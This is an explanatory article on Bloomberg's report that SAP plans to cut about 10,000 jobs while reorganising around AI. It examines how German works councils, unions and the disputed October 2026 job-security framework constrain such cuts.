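# How labour negotiations and works councils constrain SAP's reported plan to cut 10,000 jobs

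## The reported job cuts and who represents SAP's employees

SAP is a German software company headquartered in Walldorf, near Heidelberg. Its main product is enterprise resource planning software, which large firms use to run their accounts, purchasing, payroll and stock. On 26 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 of its more than 110,000 jobs as it reorganises around artificial intelligence. SAP had not confirmed the report by early December.

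Executives at a company in Germany cannot settle a cut of that size alone, because German law gives employees a share in company decisions, called codetermination (Mitbestimmung). Employees exercise it through works councils, which the staff of each workplace elect, and through seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Bloomberg's sources said the final number could still change after talks with labour representatives.

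### What Bloomberg and WirtschaftsWoche reported

Christina Kyriasoglou based her Bloomberg story on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *SAP 'continuously reviews its organization' as 10,000 job cuts loom* (Dina, 2026) reports that they described cuts of at least 10,000 jobs, or at least 9% of the workforce. SAP had asked every department to find areas to cut, with the main focus on product and engineering, and on sales. *SAP reportedly plans to lay off 10,000+ employees amid AI push* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the same account, including that the scope could still change.

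In its half-year report, SAP (2026) counted 112,019 full-time equivalents on 30 June, a measure that combines part-time posts into full-time ones. Research and development had 38,309 and sales and marketing had 27,382, together nearly 59% of the total. If all 10,000 jobs came from those two functions, they would lose about 15% of their staff. Since every department has to look for savings, the two functions would presumably lose a smaller share than that, at least if the total stays near 10,000.

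A day after Bloomberg, the German business weekly WirtschaftsWoche published its own story, with an insider's words as the headline, "Es kursieren bereits Listen" ("Lists are already circulating"). *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the story. The insider said that the plans had become concrete some weeks earlier, that quotas differed between areas, and that some departments were to shrink by up to 20%. According to the insider, SAP would announce the programme with its annual results in late January 2027.

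The January date has better support than the other details. An employee representative confirmed it to WirtschaftsWoche, and SAP also announced its last big restructuring in January, in 2024. The lists and the 20% quotas seem to come only from insiders. It is also unclear whether the lists contain positions or names. Listing positions that a department could do without is ordinary planning, but listing named people would suggest that SAP had gone much further before talking to anyone.

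Nobody has reported how many of the jobs are in Germany, as Cornelißen points out. SAP had 51,345 full-time equivalents in all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa in June, about 46% of its total, so Dina cannot be right that most of its staff work in Germany.

### Why SAP speaks of "AI-first"

SAP calls its business strategy "AI-first, suite-first" in a passage about training budgets in its half-year report. The company has not applied the phrase "AI-first" to any job cuts, because it has not acknowledged any.

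The strategy responds to investors' fear that customers will need less of SAP's traditional software once AI can do the work that people now do with it. SAP depends largely on subscriptions, and by early July 2026 its shares had lost about a third of their value since January, according to The Next Web's *SAP freezes hiring and travel to shovel cash into AI* (2026). In March, chief executive Christian Klein said that SAP would move away from regular subscriptions and charge customers by how much AI they use, in an interview for Bloomberg's *SAP CEO Pushes AI Turnaround With New Teams, Use-Based Pricing* (2026). In May, SAP presented a set of AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks with little supervision. Klein also took over much of the responsibility for AI products. Product and sales, the two functions that Bloomberg's sources named as the focus of the cuts, are both losing their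 board members. Product chief Muhammad Alam leaves when his contract ends in March 2027, and sales chief Thomas Saueressig is leaving to run the cloud provider Ionos.

All this costs money, and on 1 July the executive board told staff by email that SAP would "exclusively focus new hiring on selected profiles only, mainly core AI roles". It also stopped internal travel unrelated to AI development and cut spending on suppliers. The board described this as a balance between "where we invest and where we save", and a spokesperson said that customer-facing work and critical AI projects would keep their full funding. *Software Giant SAP Stops Most Travel and Hiring* (Cox, 2026) cites a current employee who said that the freeze was still in force in early August and that management had brought it up again at a recent global staff meeting.

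AI could lead to job cuts at SAP in two ways, which press reports tend to conflate. It could take over tasks, so that SAP needs fewer people to do them. SAP could also cut payroll to help pay for AI, which is expensive. Finance chief Dominik Asam pointed to the first in SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q2 2026* (2026), where he described the company as using AI on itself to become more effective and efficient. The July email is entirely about the second. The reason SAP relies on could matter a lot for an employee in Germany who contests a dismissal.

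SAP reported an operating profit of €5.4 billion for the first half of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, so losses do not explain the reported cuts. It booked €19 million in restructuring costs in those six months, compared with about €3 billion in total for its 2024 restructuring programme. SAP may have been considering new cuts by the end of June, but it had not yet booked costs on that scale.

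Headcount was still growing at that point, by about 3,100 full-time equivalents in twelve months. At a Morgan Stanley conference in the third week of November, Asam said it had gone up "a little bit" over the year and that he "would be really surprised" if the trend did not reverse. Deutscher takes this to mean that SAP expects its headcount to fall, which seems fair, but that is far from announcing 10,000 cuts. A company that has hardly hired since July will shrink somewhat even without a programme of job cuts.

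### Timeline, July 2026 to January 2027

The October 2026 agreement in the table is a framework between SAP and employee representatives in Germany, and accounts conflict on whether it rules out dismissals. The early December entry comes from *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* (2026), on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten. In that article, Klein refused to guarantee the tasks that employees do today, a narrower refusal than the headline's "no job guarantee" suggests.

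| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The executive board freezes most hiring and non-essential travel | The Next Web |
| 23 July | SAP publishes its second-quarter results; Asam speaks of using AI to transform SAP itself | SAP |
| 6 August | An employee says the freeze is still in force | Cox |
| Early October | Handelsblatt reports the October 2026 agreement; IG Metall criticises it | Cornelißen |
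| Third week of November | Asam says he would be surprised if headcount growth did not reverse; Saueressig announces his departure | Dina |
| 26 November | Bloomberg reports a plan to cut at least 10,000 jobs | Dina |
| 27 November | WirtschaftsWoche reports lists and quotas of up to 20% | Cornelißen |
| By 3 December | Klein declines to guarantee employees their present tasks | *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* |
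| End of December | The older works agreement on job security expires, according to the German IT news site heise | Cornelißen |
| Late January 2027 | SAP presents its annual results; insiders expect it to announce the programme then | Cornelißen |

If both dates hold, the older protection will expire a few weeks before the announcement, which would explain why so much of the argument in Germany is about what replaces it.

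### Job cuts, voluntary exits and dismissals

Deutscher and CNA's *SAP reportedly considering at least 10,000 job cuts in AI restructuring* (2026) write of layoffs, while Bloomberg's headline refers to "roles". The difference matters because SAP could cut 10,000 positions without giving notice to 10,000 people.

A position is an entry in a staffing plan. SAP can delete it by retraining the person who holds it for another post, or by not hiring a successor when that person resigns or retires.

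A voluntary exit goes further, because someone leaves who might otherwise have stayed. The employee and the company sign a termination agreement, usually with severance pay, or agree on early retirement. The employee can refuse the offer and stay employed. The exit is voluntary in legal terms, but people do feel pressure to accept.

In a compulsory redundancy (betriebsbedingte Kündigung), the employer ends the contract for operational reasons, whether or not the employee agrees. German law sets conditions for this, and the employee has three weeks to challenge the dismissal before a labour court. In the SAP dispute, the arguments about "protection until 2028" concern protection from compulsory redundancy. Even a ban with no loopholes would leave SAP free to reduce its German staff by every other route.

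SAP has used those other routes before. In 2024 around 3,500 employees in Germany left with severance payments, according to heise online's *Like brushing your teeth*. They left through a voluntary leave programme that SAP had agreed with employee representatives, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

Ordinary departures could also reduce SAP's workforce considerably. SAP put its employee turnover at 5.6% in mid-2026. If that is an annual rate, as comparison with earlier figures suggests, roughly 6,000 people leave each year, whatever the reason. With hiring frozen, many of those jobs would stay unfilled.

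The reported 10,000 could be a gross figure, which counts jobs cut but not new hires, or a net reduction in SAP's workforce. The 2024 programme removed about 10,000 positions, but total headcount stayed roughly flat because SAP was hiring for new roles at the same time. As far as other outlets' reports show, Bloomberg's sources did not specify which kind of figure the new one is. Asam's remark about headcount hints at a net reduction but gives no size for it.

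### Who represents the employees

Press accounts disagree on who will negotiate with SAP. Dina refers to "labour representatives", Deutscher to a "labor council", and *SAP erwägt neuen massiven Stellenabbau* (2026), from the Swiss trade site Inside IT, to trade unions. The reference to unions is probably loose wording, because under German law it is the works council, a separate body from a union, that negotiates with an employer over large staff cuts.

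The works council (Betriebsrat) represents all employees in a workplace except senior executives, whether or not they belong to a union. Employees elect it by secret ballot every four years, and the most recent regular elections took place between March and May 2026. Larger workplaces elect more members, and a site with 8,000 employees elects 35. The council has rights to information and consultation, and the employer needs its consent on some matters. It can sign a works agreement (Betriebsvereinbarung), a written contract that binds the workplace directly, but it may not call a strike. SAP had no works council in Germany until 2006.

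A company with several works councils must form a company works council (Gesamtbetriebsrat). Staff do not elect its members; each local council sends one or two of its own. The company works council handles matters that affect several sites and that no single site can settle, which would probably include a restructuring across all of SAP's German offices. It cannot give orders to the local councils, and each of them keeps its say over its own site. SAP has more than one company in Germany, and the company works councils of a group can also set up a council for the whole group.

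Above the national level, an SE works council represents SAP's employees across Europe. SAP has been an SE, or European company, since 2014, and companies of this kind have such a council. Its members come from the individual countries, under rules that SAP and employee representatives agreed when the company changed its legal form. The council has rights to information and consultation on cross-border matters, which would surely include a plan that affects every department worldwide.

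Two of SAP's works councils have similar names. The "SE works council" is the European body, while "the works council of SAP SE" is the German council at the parent company, SAP SE. In 2025 heise online quoted Andreas Hahn, chairman of the European body, which it called the European Works Council, and Eberhard Schick, chairman of the parent company's council. Works council elections have taken place since, so the chairmen may have changed.

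Employees also have seats on the supervisory board. After SAP changed its legal form in 2014, the board had 18 members, nine of them from the employee side, with the employee seats divided among European countries. Only trade unions may nominate candidates for some of the German seats, and employees vote on those candidates in a separate ballot. IG Metall and ver.di went to court to keep that ballot when SAP's rules provided for a smaller board without it. The European Court of Justice sided with them in October 2022, as did Germany's Federal Labour Court in March 2023. Employee members have the same duties as other board members and must act in the company's interest. They hear of plans early and bring the employees' view to the board, but they do not bargain for the staff as a works council does.

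The two unions involved at SAP are IG Metall, which began in the metal and engineering industries and also organises IT workers, and ver.di, which covers services. Employees join individually and pay dues, and the members elect the union's delegates and officers. A union therefore represents its members, not the whole SAP workforce, which does not choose it. In practice the distinction is less clear, because union members also stand for election to the works council.

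Only unions can conclude a collective agreement (Tarifvertrag), which sets pay and conditions and sometimes includes job security, and only unions can call a lawful strike to get one. SAP has traditionally had no collective agreement, which is unusual for a German company of its size, and there is no sign that this changed in 2026. The job security arrangement that expires in December is a works agreement, according to the heise report that Cornelißen cites. SAP's works council therefore handles much of what a union would negotiate at a German carmaker, but it cannot threaten a strike.

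None of these bodies has a mandate outside Europe. In June, SAP had 28,195 full-time equivalents in the Americas and 32,479 in Asia and the Pacific, together 54% of the company. Those employees are not represented in the talks, which could still change the number of job cuts, according to Bloomberg's sources.

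## What SAP, the works council and IG Metall say

SAP or its chief executive answered questions about the reported cuts from at least five news outlets between 26 November and 3 December 2026, and the answers hardly changed. The employee side's position is less clear because IG Metall's main criticism dates from October, before Bloomberg's story, and the works council's recorded views on SAP's staffing come mainly from a pay dispute in 2025.

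### SAP: no decisions, but changing roles

In its first response, SAP told Bloomberg that it "continuously reviews its organization" to keep it in line with its strategy and its customers' needs. It would not say whether it was planning job cuts, according to trend.at's *SAP soll Abbau von rund 10 Prozent aller Jobs planen* (2026).

SAP gave WirtschaftsWoche a fuller reply, which Cornelißen quotes. It said that AI was rapidly changing the business environment and that roles and functions would develop, but that beyond that it had taken no decisions on further measures. Netzwoche's *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026) reports that SAP also told the Süddeutsche Zeitung it had not decided anything. Fortune received an English version of the WirtschaftsWoche reply, and Fore's *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers* (2026) quotes SAP as saying that "no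 decisions have been made regarding any further measures". SAP added that it does not comment on speculation.

None of this contradicts Bloomberg's report that SAP was preparing a plan and that the number could still change. A company can ask every department for savings and still truthfully say that it has decided nothing. SAP also has a legal reason to choose its words carefully, because it must consult employee representatives before it settles on large cuts.

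Inside IT reads the statement as a set of stock phrases that companies mostly use around job cuts, and concludes that SAP is probably planning something. That is a reasonable guess, but the wording is weak evidence for it, because a company that never comments on speculation would say much the same with or without a plan.

Chief executive Christian Klein told the weekly Die Zeit that he could not promise employees that all jobs would still exist in their current form in twelve months. He would neither confirm nor deny the reports of 10,000 cuts, according to *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation*. The news agency dts summarised the interview on 3 December.

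Taken literally, Klein's statement would be true even if a developer kept the same contract while AI took over half of the work. But he was speaking a week after the reports, to readers who included his own staff, and could have assured them that nobody in Germany would lose their job against their will. The dts summary includes no such assurance.

### SAP's business argument

Klein's case for change is mostly about speed. In August, months before the reports, he urged SAP to move faster because of competitors in the United States and China. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *SAP-Chef zu KI-Transformation* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "They all want to beat us". He also spoke of "a very, very large transformation". In the December interview he said the change would probably go deeper than SAP's move to the cloud, when the company went from selling software that customers ran themselves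 to renting it out over the internet.

The argument does not depend on SAP being in trouble. Revenue rose 13% from a year earlier to €10.27 billion in the latest quarter, and profit grew at a similar rate, according to Fore. SAP's shares were still down about 15% for the year in early December, though they had recovered a good part of the loss they showed in July. Klein would presumably say that a company should reorganise while it can still afford to retrain people and pay severance. Employee representatives can reply that a company with growing profits has time to reorganise without dismissals.

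Klein also said that SAP needs 400 to 500 new data scientists, who build statistical and AI models, and more staff to introduce new products at customers, according to Netzwoche, which cites the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Netzwoche infers that total headcount could stay stable despite the cuts.

The numbers given so far do not support the inference that headcount will hold steady. Five hundred data scientists would replace only 5% of 10,000 jobs, so SAP would have to add around 9,500 people in other roles, and Netzwoche gives no figure for the customer-facing staff. Finance chief Dominik Asam's November remark also pointed to a lower headcount. The two executives may have had different periods in mind, or the inference may be too generous.

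The 2024 programme gives the inference some support. Inside IT reports that SAP now employs about 113,000 people, nearly 6,000 more than before that programme. However, this growth does little for employees whose jobs are cut unless SAP offers them one of the new positions.

In a commentary for Fortune in May, Klein also wrote that AI models alone would not produce better business results. He described a division of labour in which people set priorities and answer for the outcome while AI systems carry out the work. This is compatible with employing far fewer people, but it commits him to the view that human judgement is part of what SAP sells, and a works council could remind him of that.

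### The works council

The reports by Cornelißen, Inside IT, Netzwoche and trend.at contain no reaction to the planned cuts from a named member of SAP's works council. The employee representative who spoke to WirtschaftsWoche confirmed only the January date, so their position on the cuts is unknown.

The council's view of the October 2026 agreement is also available only second-hand. Bloomberg writes that the works council negotiated an employment guarantee until 2028, but Cornelißen, who compares the conflicting accounts, quotes nobody from the council calling it that. It would help employees a good deal if the council said plainly what it believes it signed, even if a court might read the text differently.

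The 2024 programme, which combined voluntary exits with retraining, is a better guide to the council's approach. The case for bargaining this way again is fairly strong, though the argument that follows is a reconstruction, not the council's own statement.

SAP's and the works council's interests are closest on retraining, because SAP wants new skills and the council wants its colleagues to stay. Someone who has spent ten years building or selling SAP's purchasing software knows how customers use it, and could probably learn to introduce an AI version within months. Retraining the same person as a data scientist would take much longer, and for many people it would not work at all. The council would therefore want to know how many jobs SAP plans to create at customers, since many of its colleagues could probably fill them.

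SAP's own research supports the council here. The company's Future of Work Research Lab surveyed 4,016 employees and managers around the world, and 88% of the employees said that AI had already changed their jobs. Fore reports that half of those changes came without proper guidance from superiors. Among top executives, 72% said that most organisations claiming to transform work with AI were just automating existing jobs faster. Autumn Krauss, the lab's chief scientist, warned that companies may be optimising work for efficiency when they should design it for value. The survey was not a study of SAP's own workforce, so it cannot show that SAP has made these mistakes. SAP would still find it awkward to refuse a detailed retraining plan after publishing these findings.

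Internal transfers need less preparation. The council can press SAP to fill posts left empty by the hiring freeze with employees whose own positions are being cut, before it recruits externally. This works only if the vacancies are in areas SAP wants to keep, and managers in departments with a savings quota may cut the empty posts first.

SAP has a reason to pay for voluntary exits because they avoid court cases over dismissals. But it does not fully control who leaves. Experienced people who are close to retirement or can easily find work elsewhere have the most reason to accept an offer.

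In 2025, Eberhard Schick, then chairman of the works council, complained that a low pay rise would "not motivate the workforce to fill the gaps" left by many experienced colleagues who had departed the year before (heise online, *Salary increases at SAP*). A voluntary programme can make work harder for those who stay, even if it is fair to everyone who leaves. The council therefore has reason to bargain over workloads as well as severance.

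### IG Metall

IG Metall's Heidelberg branch criticised the new framework between SAP and the employee representatives on 1 October 2026. This was eight weeks before Bloomberg's story, so the criticism was not a reaction to the reported plan to cut 10,000 jobs. The title of the branch's article translates as "New framework protects severance pay, but not jobs". According to Cornelißen's summary, the branch objects that the framework does not expressly exclude compulsory redundancies and mainly regulates how much severance people receive.

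An example illustrates the union's point. Suppose SAP offers a developer in Walldorf a year's pay to leave. If the company has promised in writing not to dismiss anyone, the developer can refuse and stay, and SAP has to improve the offer or find the developer other work. Without that promise, the developer has to wonder whether refusing will lead to dismissal next year. The developer could contest the dismissal in court, but many people would rather take the money than spend months finding out whether they still have a job. An explicit bar on dismissals therefore also helps employees who never come close to being dismissed, because it gives them more bargaining power when they negotiate an exit.

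Fixed severance terms give employees some protection, because they make dismissals more expensive and stop managers from offering poor terms to employees who do not know what to ask for. But they also let SAP estimate and budget for the cost of dismissals. If the union has read the framework correctly, SAP has not promised to avoid dismissals.

In the works council's defence, it cannot threaten a strike, and severance terms may have been the most that SAP would sign. IG Metall did not have to close the deal, and it has its own interest in a collective agreement on job security, because the union would then negotiate in the council's place. Its reading of the framework could still be right.

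IG Metall has its own list in works council elections, called Pro Mitbestimmung ("for codetermination"), and Johannes Reich spoke for that list in 2025. Members of the works council may therefore disagree among themselves about the framework.

Neither ver.di nor the employee members of the supervisory board appear in the accounts by Cornelißen, Inside IT, Netzwoche and trend.at, though they may have commented elsewhere. The board members must keep the board's business confidential, so they might know a good deal about the plan and be unable to discuss it.

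### The 2025 pay dispute

For 2025, the works council and IG Metall both asked for a pay rise of at least 5%, but SAP granted an average of 2.4%, backdated to January. Each person's rise depended on their manager's assessment of their performance, and half of the workforce got less than the average. The employee representatives expected most employees to get at least 0.72%. On a salary of €80,000 that is €576 a year, compared with €4,000 for the 5% they had demanded.

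Julia Wegner, a union secretary at IG Metall in Heidelberg, called the outcome "a more than inadequate result for SAP employees". SAP responded that higher salaries also raise its contributions to pensions and employee shares, and put the average increase at 5.3% with the share scheme included. IG Metall acknowledged that many employees would benefit from bonuses, which had risen by 8% to 16%, heise online reports.

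Both sets of figures could be correct, since SAP counted total pay and the employee side counted salary. Their figures for the job cuts could easily differ in a similar way, because SAP might present a net figure after new hiring while the works council counts the people who have to leave.

The two sides also argued about pay for younger staff. SAP has a separate salary budget for people in their first two to three years, but IG Metall said that those who joined after a cut-off date got no rise. Reich said the pay system "massively disadvantages" employees who want to become more valuable by gaining experience, particularly in their first ten years. SAP did not comment on this. The complaint matters more now that SAP wants its staff to learn new work, because employees have less reason to retrain if their pay does not reflect it.

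Severance costs from 2024 helped halve SAP's profit to €3.15 billion. The company paid departing employees generously, then offered those who stayed less than half of what their representatives had asked for. At least some of them will probably remember this in the coming talks.

However, the episode is a poor guide to who will prevail over the job cuts, because SAP could set the size of the pay rise largely on its own. Large job cuts give the works council stronger rights, including a way to obtain compensation that SAP cannot simply refuse.

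### Points of disagreement

1. **A written ban on dismissals.** IG Metall's Heidelberg branch says staff in Germany need an explicit one. SAP has offered none in its statements on the reported cuts.
2. **The purpose of the October 2026 agreement.** Bloomberg describes it as an employment guarantee that the works council won. IG Metall describes it as a set of rules on severance.
3. **What SAP owes people whose tasks disappear.** Klein will not guarantee present tasks. The employee side has every reason to demand retraining or another post before anyone discusses leaving, though the works council has yet to be quoted on this.
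4. **The effect of departures on those who stay.** Schick said that the 2024 exits left gaps for others to fill. SAP talks about new roles and has not said who would do the remaining work in the meantime.
5. **Rewards for the remaining staff.** SAP counts shares and pension contributions as part of a pay rise, while the works council and IG Metall look at the salary.

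## Does the October 2026 agreement rule out dismissals in Germany?

The October 2026 agreement probably does not rule out dismissals in Germany, at least not expressly. Bloomberg and Handelsblatt describe it as a job guarantee until 2028, but IG Metall's Heidelberg branch says it contains no express ban on compulsory redundancies, and the news site heise also rejects the description. Cornelißen, who compares these accounts, quotes no clause from the agreement, so for now the answer depends on how far to trust each summary.

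### Two accounts of one agreement

Like Bloomberg, WirtschaftsWoche reports a guarantee, citing a Handelsblatt report from early October. WirtschaftsWoche concludes that SAP would have to make any cuts in Germany through voluntary exits and early retirement, as it did in 2024. Dina also mentions a "job guarantee through 2028".

All four outlets may rely on one original source. Dina retells Bloomberg's story, and WirtschaftsWoche cites Handelsblatt. Bloomberg published eight weeks after Handelsblatt and could have taken its report of the guarantee from there. Bloomberg's report deserves more weight if its reporter checked the claim with someone who had read the agreement, but the retellings don't mention such a check.

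heise contradicted the claim on the day of Bloomberg's story, in an article called *SAP: KI zuerst, 10.000 Mitarbeiter weniger* ("SAP: AI first, 10,000 fewer employees"). According to Cornelißen, it called the phrase "Beschäftigungssicherung bis Ende 2028" (job security until the end of 2028) wrong and added that the existing works agreement on job security expires at the end of 2026. The expiry date proves little by itself, because SAP could have agreed a new guarantee that starts in 2027. IG Metall's criticism is more useful here. The union branch accepts that a new framework exists and objects that the ban is missing from it. heise may have relied on the union, in which case the two denials also go back to one source.

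Some of the confusion could come from the word "Beschäftigungssicherung" (safeguarding employment). Section 92a of the Works Constitution Act, the German law on works councils, uses it for almost anything that helps to preserve jobs, including part-time work, training and alternatives to outsourcing. The word could fairly describe a framework that covers retraining and severance and runs until the end of 2028. A reporter might then replace it with the much stronger "Beschäftigungsgarantie", or job guarantee. This is a guess, but it would explain why 2028 is repeatedly mentioned in connection with an agreement that, according to the union, guarantees no jobs.

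IG Metall has a motive to criticise the agreement harshly. On 30 April 2026 the works council of SAP SE elected Nathalie Boulay, from the list "Wir für Dich" ("We for you"), as its chair. The union's own list, Pro Mitbestimmung, got none of the leadership posts, which IG Metall complained about in the title of *Nathalie Boulay zur Betriebsratsvorsitzenden SAP SE gewählt. Pro Mitbestimmung geht leer aus* (2026). Five months later the union was criticising a deal that its rivals had probably negotiated. The rivalry could explain an unfriendly headline, but it is unlikely to have led the union to claim falsely that a clause was missing, because thousands of SAP employees could check.

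### The reported terms

| Term | What the accounts contain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 2028, according to Bloomberg and Handelsblatt | Cornelißen |
| Ban on compulsory redundancies | No express ban, according to IG Metall | Cornelißen |
| Severance | The main subject of the framework, according to IG Metall; no amounts | Cornelißen |
| Other posts in the group, retraining, pay after a transfer | No details | Cornelißen, Dina |
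| Start date | No details | Cornelißen, Dina |
| Companies covered | No details | Cornelißen, Dina |

The empty rows matter a good deal because agreements on job security commonly oblige the employer to look for other posts in the group, pay for retraining and maintain an employee's salary for some time after a move to a lower-paid job. SAP's framework probably includes some of this, since retraining was a large part of the 2024 programme. A right to a year's retraining on full pay might help some employees more than a ban on dismissals that expires in two years.

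Whether there is a gap between the old agreement and the new framework depends on when the new one takes effect. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it directly follows the old agreement. If it took effect in October, the two overlap until the end of the year, and employees can presumably rely on the stronger protection until then, unless the new text replaces the old one early.

A job security agreement may also not cover every SAP employee in Germany, because SAP has several companies there. The parties to one SAP works agreement, on house rules, are SAP SE, SAP Deutschland SE & Co. KG and the group works council, which signs for the employees. That agreement applies to every building that SAP owns or rents, now or in future. A job security agreement needs to similarly define whom it protects, and employees of smaller SAP subsidiaries would have to check whether it includes them.

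Such definitions mattered to about 40 early retirees who sued SAP in the Mannheim Labour Court. They wanted the same salary increase and inflation bonus as active staff, after SAP and the group works council signed a works agreement on the 2023 pay round. The court ruled for SAP, according to a press release from SAP's lawyers, KLIEMT.HR Lawyers (2024). Employees considering early retirement in 2027 therefore have reason to check which later agreements will still apply to them.

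### How a ban on dismissals is worded

A real ban on dismissals is usually short. It specifies the kind of dismissal and the period, and uses the word "ausgeschlossen" (excluded) or equally firm wording. A simple version for SAP could read, "The employer will not give notice for operational reasons before 1 January 2029."

A collective agreement published by AGV (2025), the employers' association of Germany's insurance companies, bans compulsory redundancies for employees who have moved house because their employer transferred them to another town. The employer may not give them notice of compulsory redundancy for 18 months after the transfer, but the protection lasts no more than 12 months after the move. The German text excludes the "Ausspruch" of a dismissal, meaning the act of giving notice. The employer therefore cannot give notice during the protected period even if the job would end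 only afterwards, a point that vaguer clauses leave open.

A duty to offer alternatives is weaker. It might read: "Before giving notice, SAP will examine whether it can offer the employee another post." SAP could look properly, find nothing suitable and dismiss the employee without breaking the agreement. If SAP did find a post, the question would be whether the employee has to accept it. Under the insurers' agreement, whether a post is reasonable depends on the person's previous work, age, health and personal circumstances, and nobody aged 55 or over has to take one that would require moving house. With such a rule at SAP, a 57-year-old developer in Walldorf could turn down a job in Berlin without being at fault.

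Some clauses only express an intention, for example that the company "will avoid" dismissals or give priority to voluntary exits. An employee would have trouble winning a case based on such a clause alone.

SAP and the works council may also have agreed that every dismissal needs the council's consent. Section 102 of the Works Constitution Act allows this, and if the council refuses, the decision can go to a conciliation board, which is a panel with a neutral chair. IG Metall reportedly complained that the agreement lacks an *express* ban on dismissals, which is compatible with a consent clause. With such a clause, "guarantee" would still be an exaggeration, but Bloomberg's account would be more accurate than the union's headline suggests.

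Even firm bans usually have exceptions. Common ones allow the employer to:

- give notice and at the same time offer a new contract on different terms (Änderungskündigung);
- dismiss employees who have refused a reasonable alternative post;
- dismiss employees who object to joining a new owner when the company sells their unit;
- reopen the agreement if business gets much worse.

Dismissals for misconduct or long illness fall outside such a ban anyway, because they are not operational.

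At SAP, the exception for people who refuse another post would probably matter most, because the company wants many of its staff to change roles and would be offering many of them new posts. If a ban defined a "reasonable" offer broadly, an engineer who refused one because they disliked the work could have little protection. The exception for poor business conditions would be harder for SAP to use while its profits are growing, though that depends on which reasons the text accepts.

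### What happens when a works agreement expires

Under Section 77 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer must make the signed text of a works agreement available to staff in the workplace. Employees can rely on the agreement in court and can give up their rights under it only with the works council's consent. If SAP dismissed someone in breach of a valid ban, the dismissal would be void, but the employee would still have to challenge it in time.

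All this assumes that the framework is a works agreement. The word "framework" could also describe a looser arrangement (Regelungsabrede), which binds only the employer and the works council. The works council could then insist that SAP keep to it, but an individual employee could not base a claim on it.

Courts interpret a works agreement much as they interpret a statute, from its wording, context and purpose. The negotiators' intentions count only if they are recognisable in the text. If the council believed it had won a guarantee against dismissals but signed a text that provided only for severance, the agreement would entitle employees only to severance.

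A works agreement can end early. Either side can terminate it with three months' notice unless they have agreed otherwise, although a fixed term normally binds both until it expires. SAP and the works council can also replace an agreement with a less favourable one. Even with a ban on dismissals until 2028 that had no loopholes, employees would therefore still depend on the council, which might give up part of the ban in the coming talks in return for something else.

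The more urgent agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In 2025 heise online reported that it protected SAP's German workforce against redundancies, and expected that SAP would probably need to offer severance payments to cut jobs in Germany. Some works agreements continue to apply after they expire until a new arrangement replaces them ("Nachwirkung", or after-effect). Under section 77(6), this is automatic only for subjects on which a conciliation board could impose a solution if the employer and works council failed to agree, such as shift schedules.

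No conciliation board can force SAP to rule out dismissals. Such a ban is voluntary, so it ends on its expiry date unless the agreement says it continues. Employees therefore cannot assume that ongoing talks about the cuts will extend the old protection into January.

A conciliation board can impose a social plan, which compensates employees for a particular set of job cuts, but it cannot make a company agree in advance on payments for cuts that nobody has planned yet. If SAP's framework is an advance agreement of this kind, its severance terms may also lapse when the framework ends.

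### An engineer whose post SAP cuts in March 2027

Suppose an engineer joined SAP in Walldorf in 2005 and earns €90,000 a year, or €7,500 a month. In March 2027 the department removes the post. Because the engineer has worked there for more than 20 years, the statutory notice period is seven months and must end on the last day of a calendar month.

If the agreement bans compulsory redundancies until the end of 2028, SAP cannot give this engineer notice in March and would have to wait until at least January 2029. The job would then end on 31 August 2029. If the clause only prevents dismissals from taking effect before 2029, SAP could give notice in June 2028 and the job would end on 31 January 2029, seven months sooner.

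If the agreement only regulates severance, SAP can give the engineer notice on 31 March 2027, and the job ends on 31 October. The engineer can still challenge the dismissal in court under ordinary dismissal law, which applies with or without an agreement. The engineer would lose 22 months of employment compared with the stricter version of the ban, worth €165,000 in salary.

The severance might be worth more than that. heise online's *Severance pay, retirement* reported that in 2024 employees with at least 20 years' service could get a special payment of 33.5 months' salary, which would be €251,250 for this engineer. Nobody has reported whether the new framework uses a similar formula, and the 2024 sum was an offer to volunteers, not compensation after a dismissal. But long-serving employees who were already thinking of leaving might care more about the severance table than about a ban on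 dismissals. Someone who joined in 2024 would have less reason to, because severance usually rises with length of service.

If the agreement contains a duty to offer alternatives, the outcome depends on what SAP offers in March. It might offer an engineer a job introducing AI products at customer companies, with three months' training and the same pay. An engineer who accepts would stay at SAP, but one who refuses because the job involves four days of travel a week could face dismissal and would have to argue that the offer was unreasonable. The same dispute could arise under a ban on dismissals with the usual exception for refused offers, so the exceptions might matter more to that engineer than whether the agreement includes a ban.

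JPMorgan analyst Toby Ogg estimated that the reported cuts could add €750 million to SAP's annual operating profit, probably in full from 2028, according to a dpa-AFX report on BÖRSE ONLINE. Ogg assumed a cost of €150,000 per employee and that SAP would reinvest half of the savings. If SAP cannot dismiss anyone in Germany before 2029, every employee there who declines to leave would still be on the payroll in 2028, and SAP would need more volunteers or more cuts elsewhere to reach €750 million.

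### Which account the evidence favours

The union's account is more credible. The union specifically says that the text contains no express ban, whereas "guarantee until 2028" is the sort of phrase people use to summarise an agreement briefly. heise's rejection adds some support, particularly because the site had described the old agreement as protection against redundancies a year earlier, so it did not generally play down such agreements.

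The best argument that the agreement rules out dismissals is that the old one reportedly did. A works council would be reluctant to give up that protection in return for a severance table, and Handelsblatt may have spoken to people who took part in the talks. But SAP did not have to renew the ban on dismissals, and the council could not force it to.

Neither SAP's reply to Bloomberg's story, as dpa-AFX quoted it, nor the summary of Christian Klein's interview in *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* mentions a job guarantee for Germany. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a company that wants to keep its options open in negotiations might not mention one anyway.

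SAP may well begin with voluntary exits whichever account is right. In 2024, twice as many German employees wanted to leave as SAP had planned for, and the company expected to turn some of them down. So WirtschaftsWoche could be right about how the cuts will start even if it is wrong about the guarantee. The agreement's wording would become decisive if too few employees volunteered, or if SAP wanted to keep those who did.

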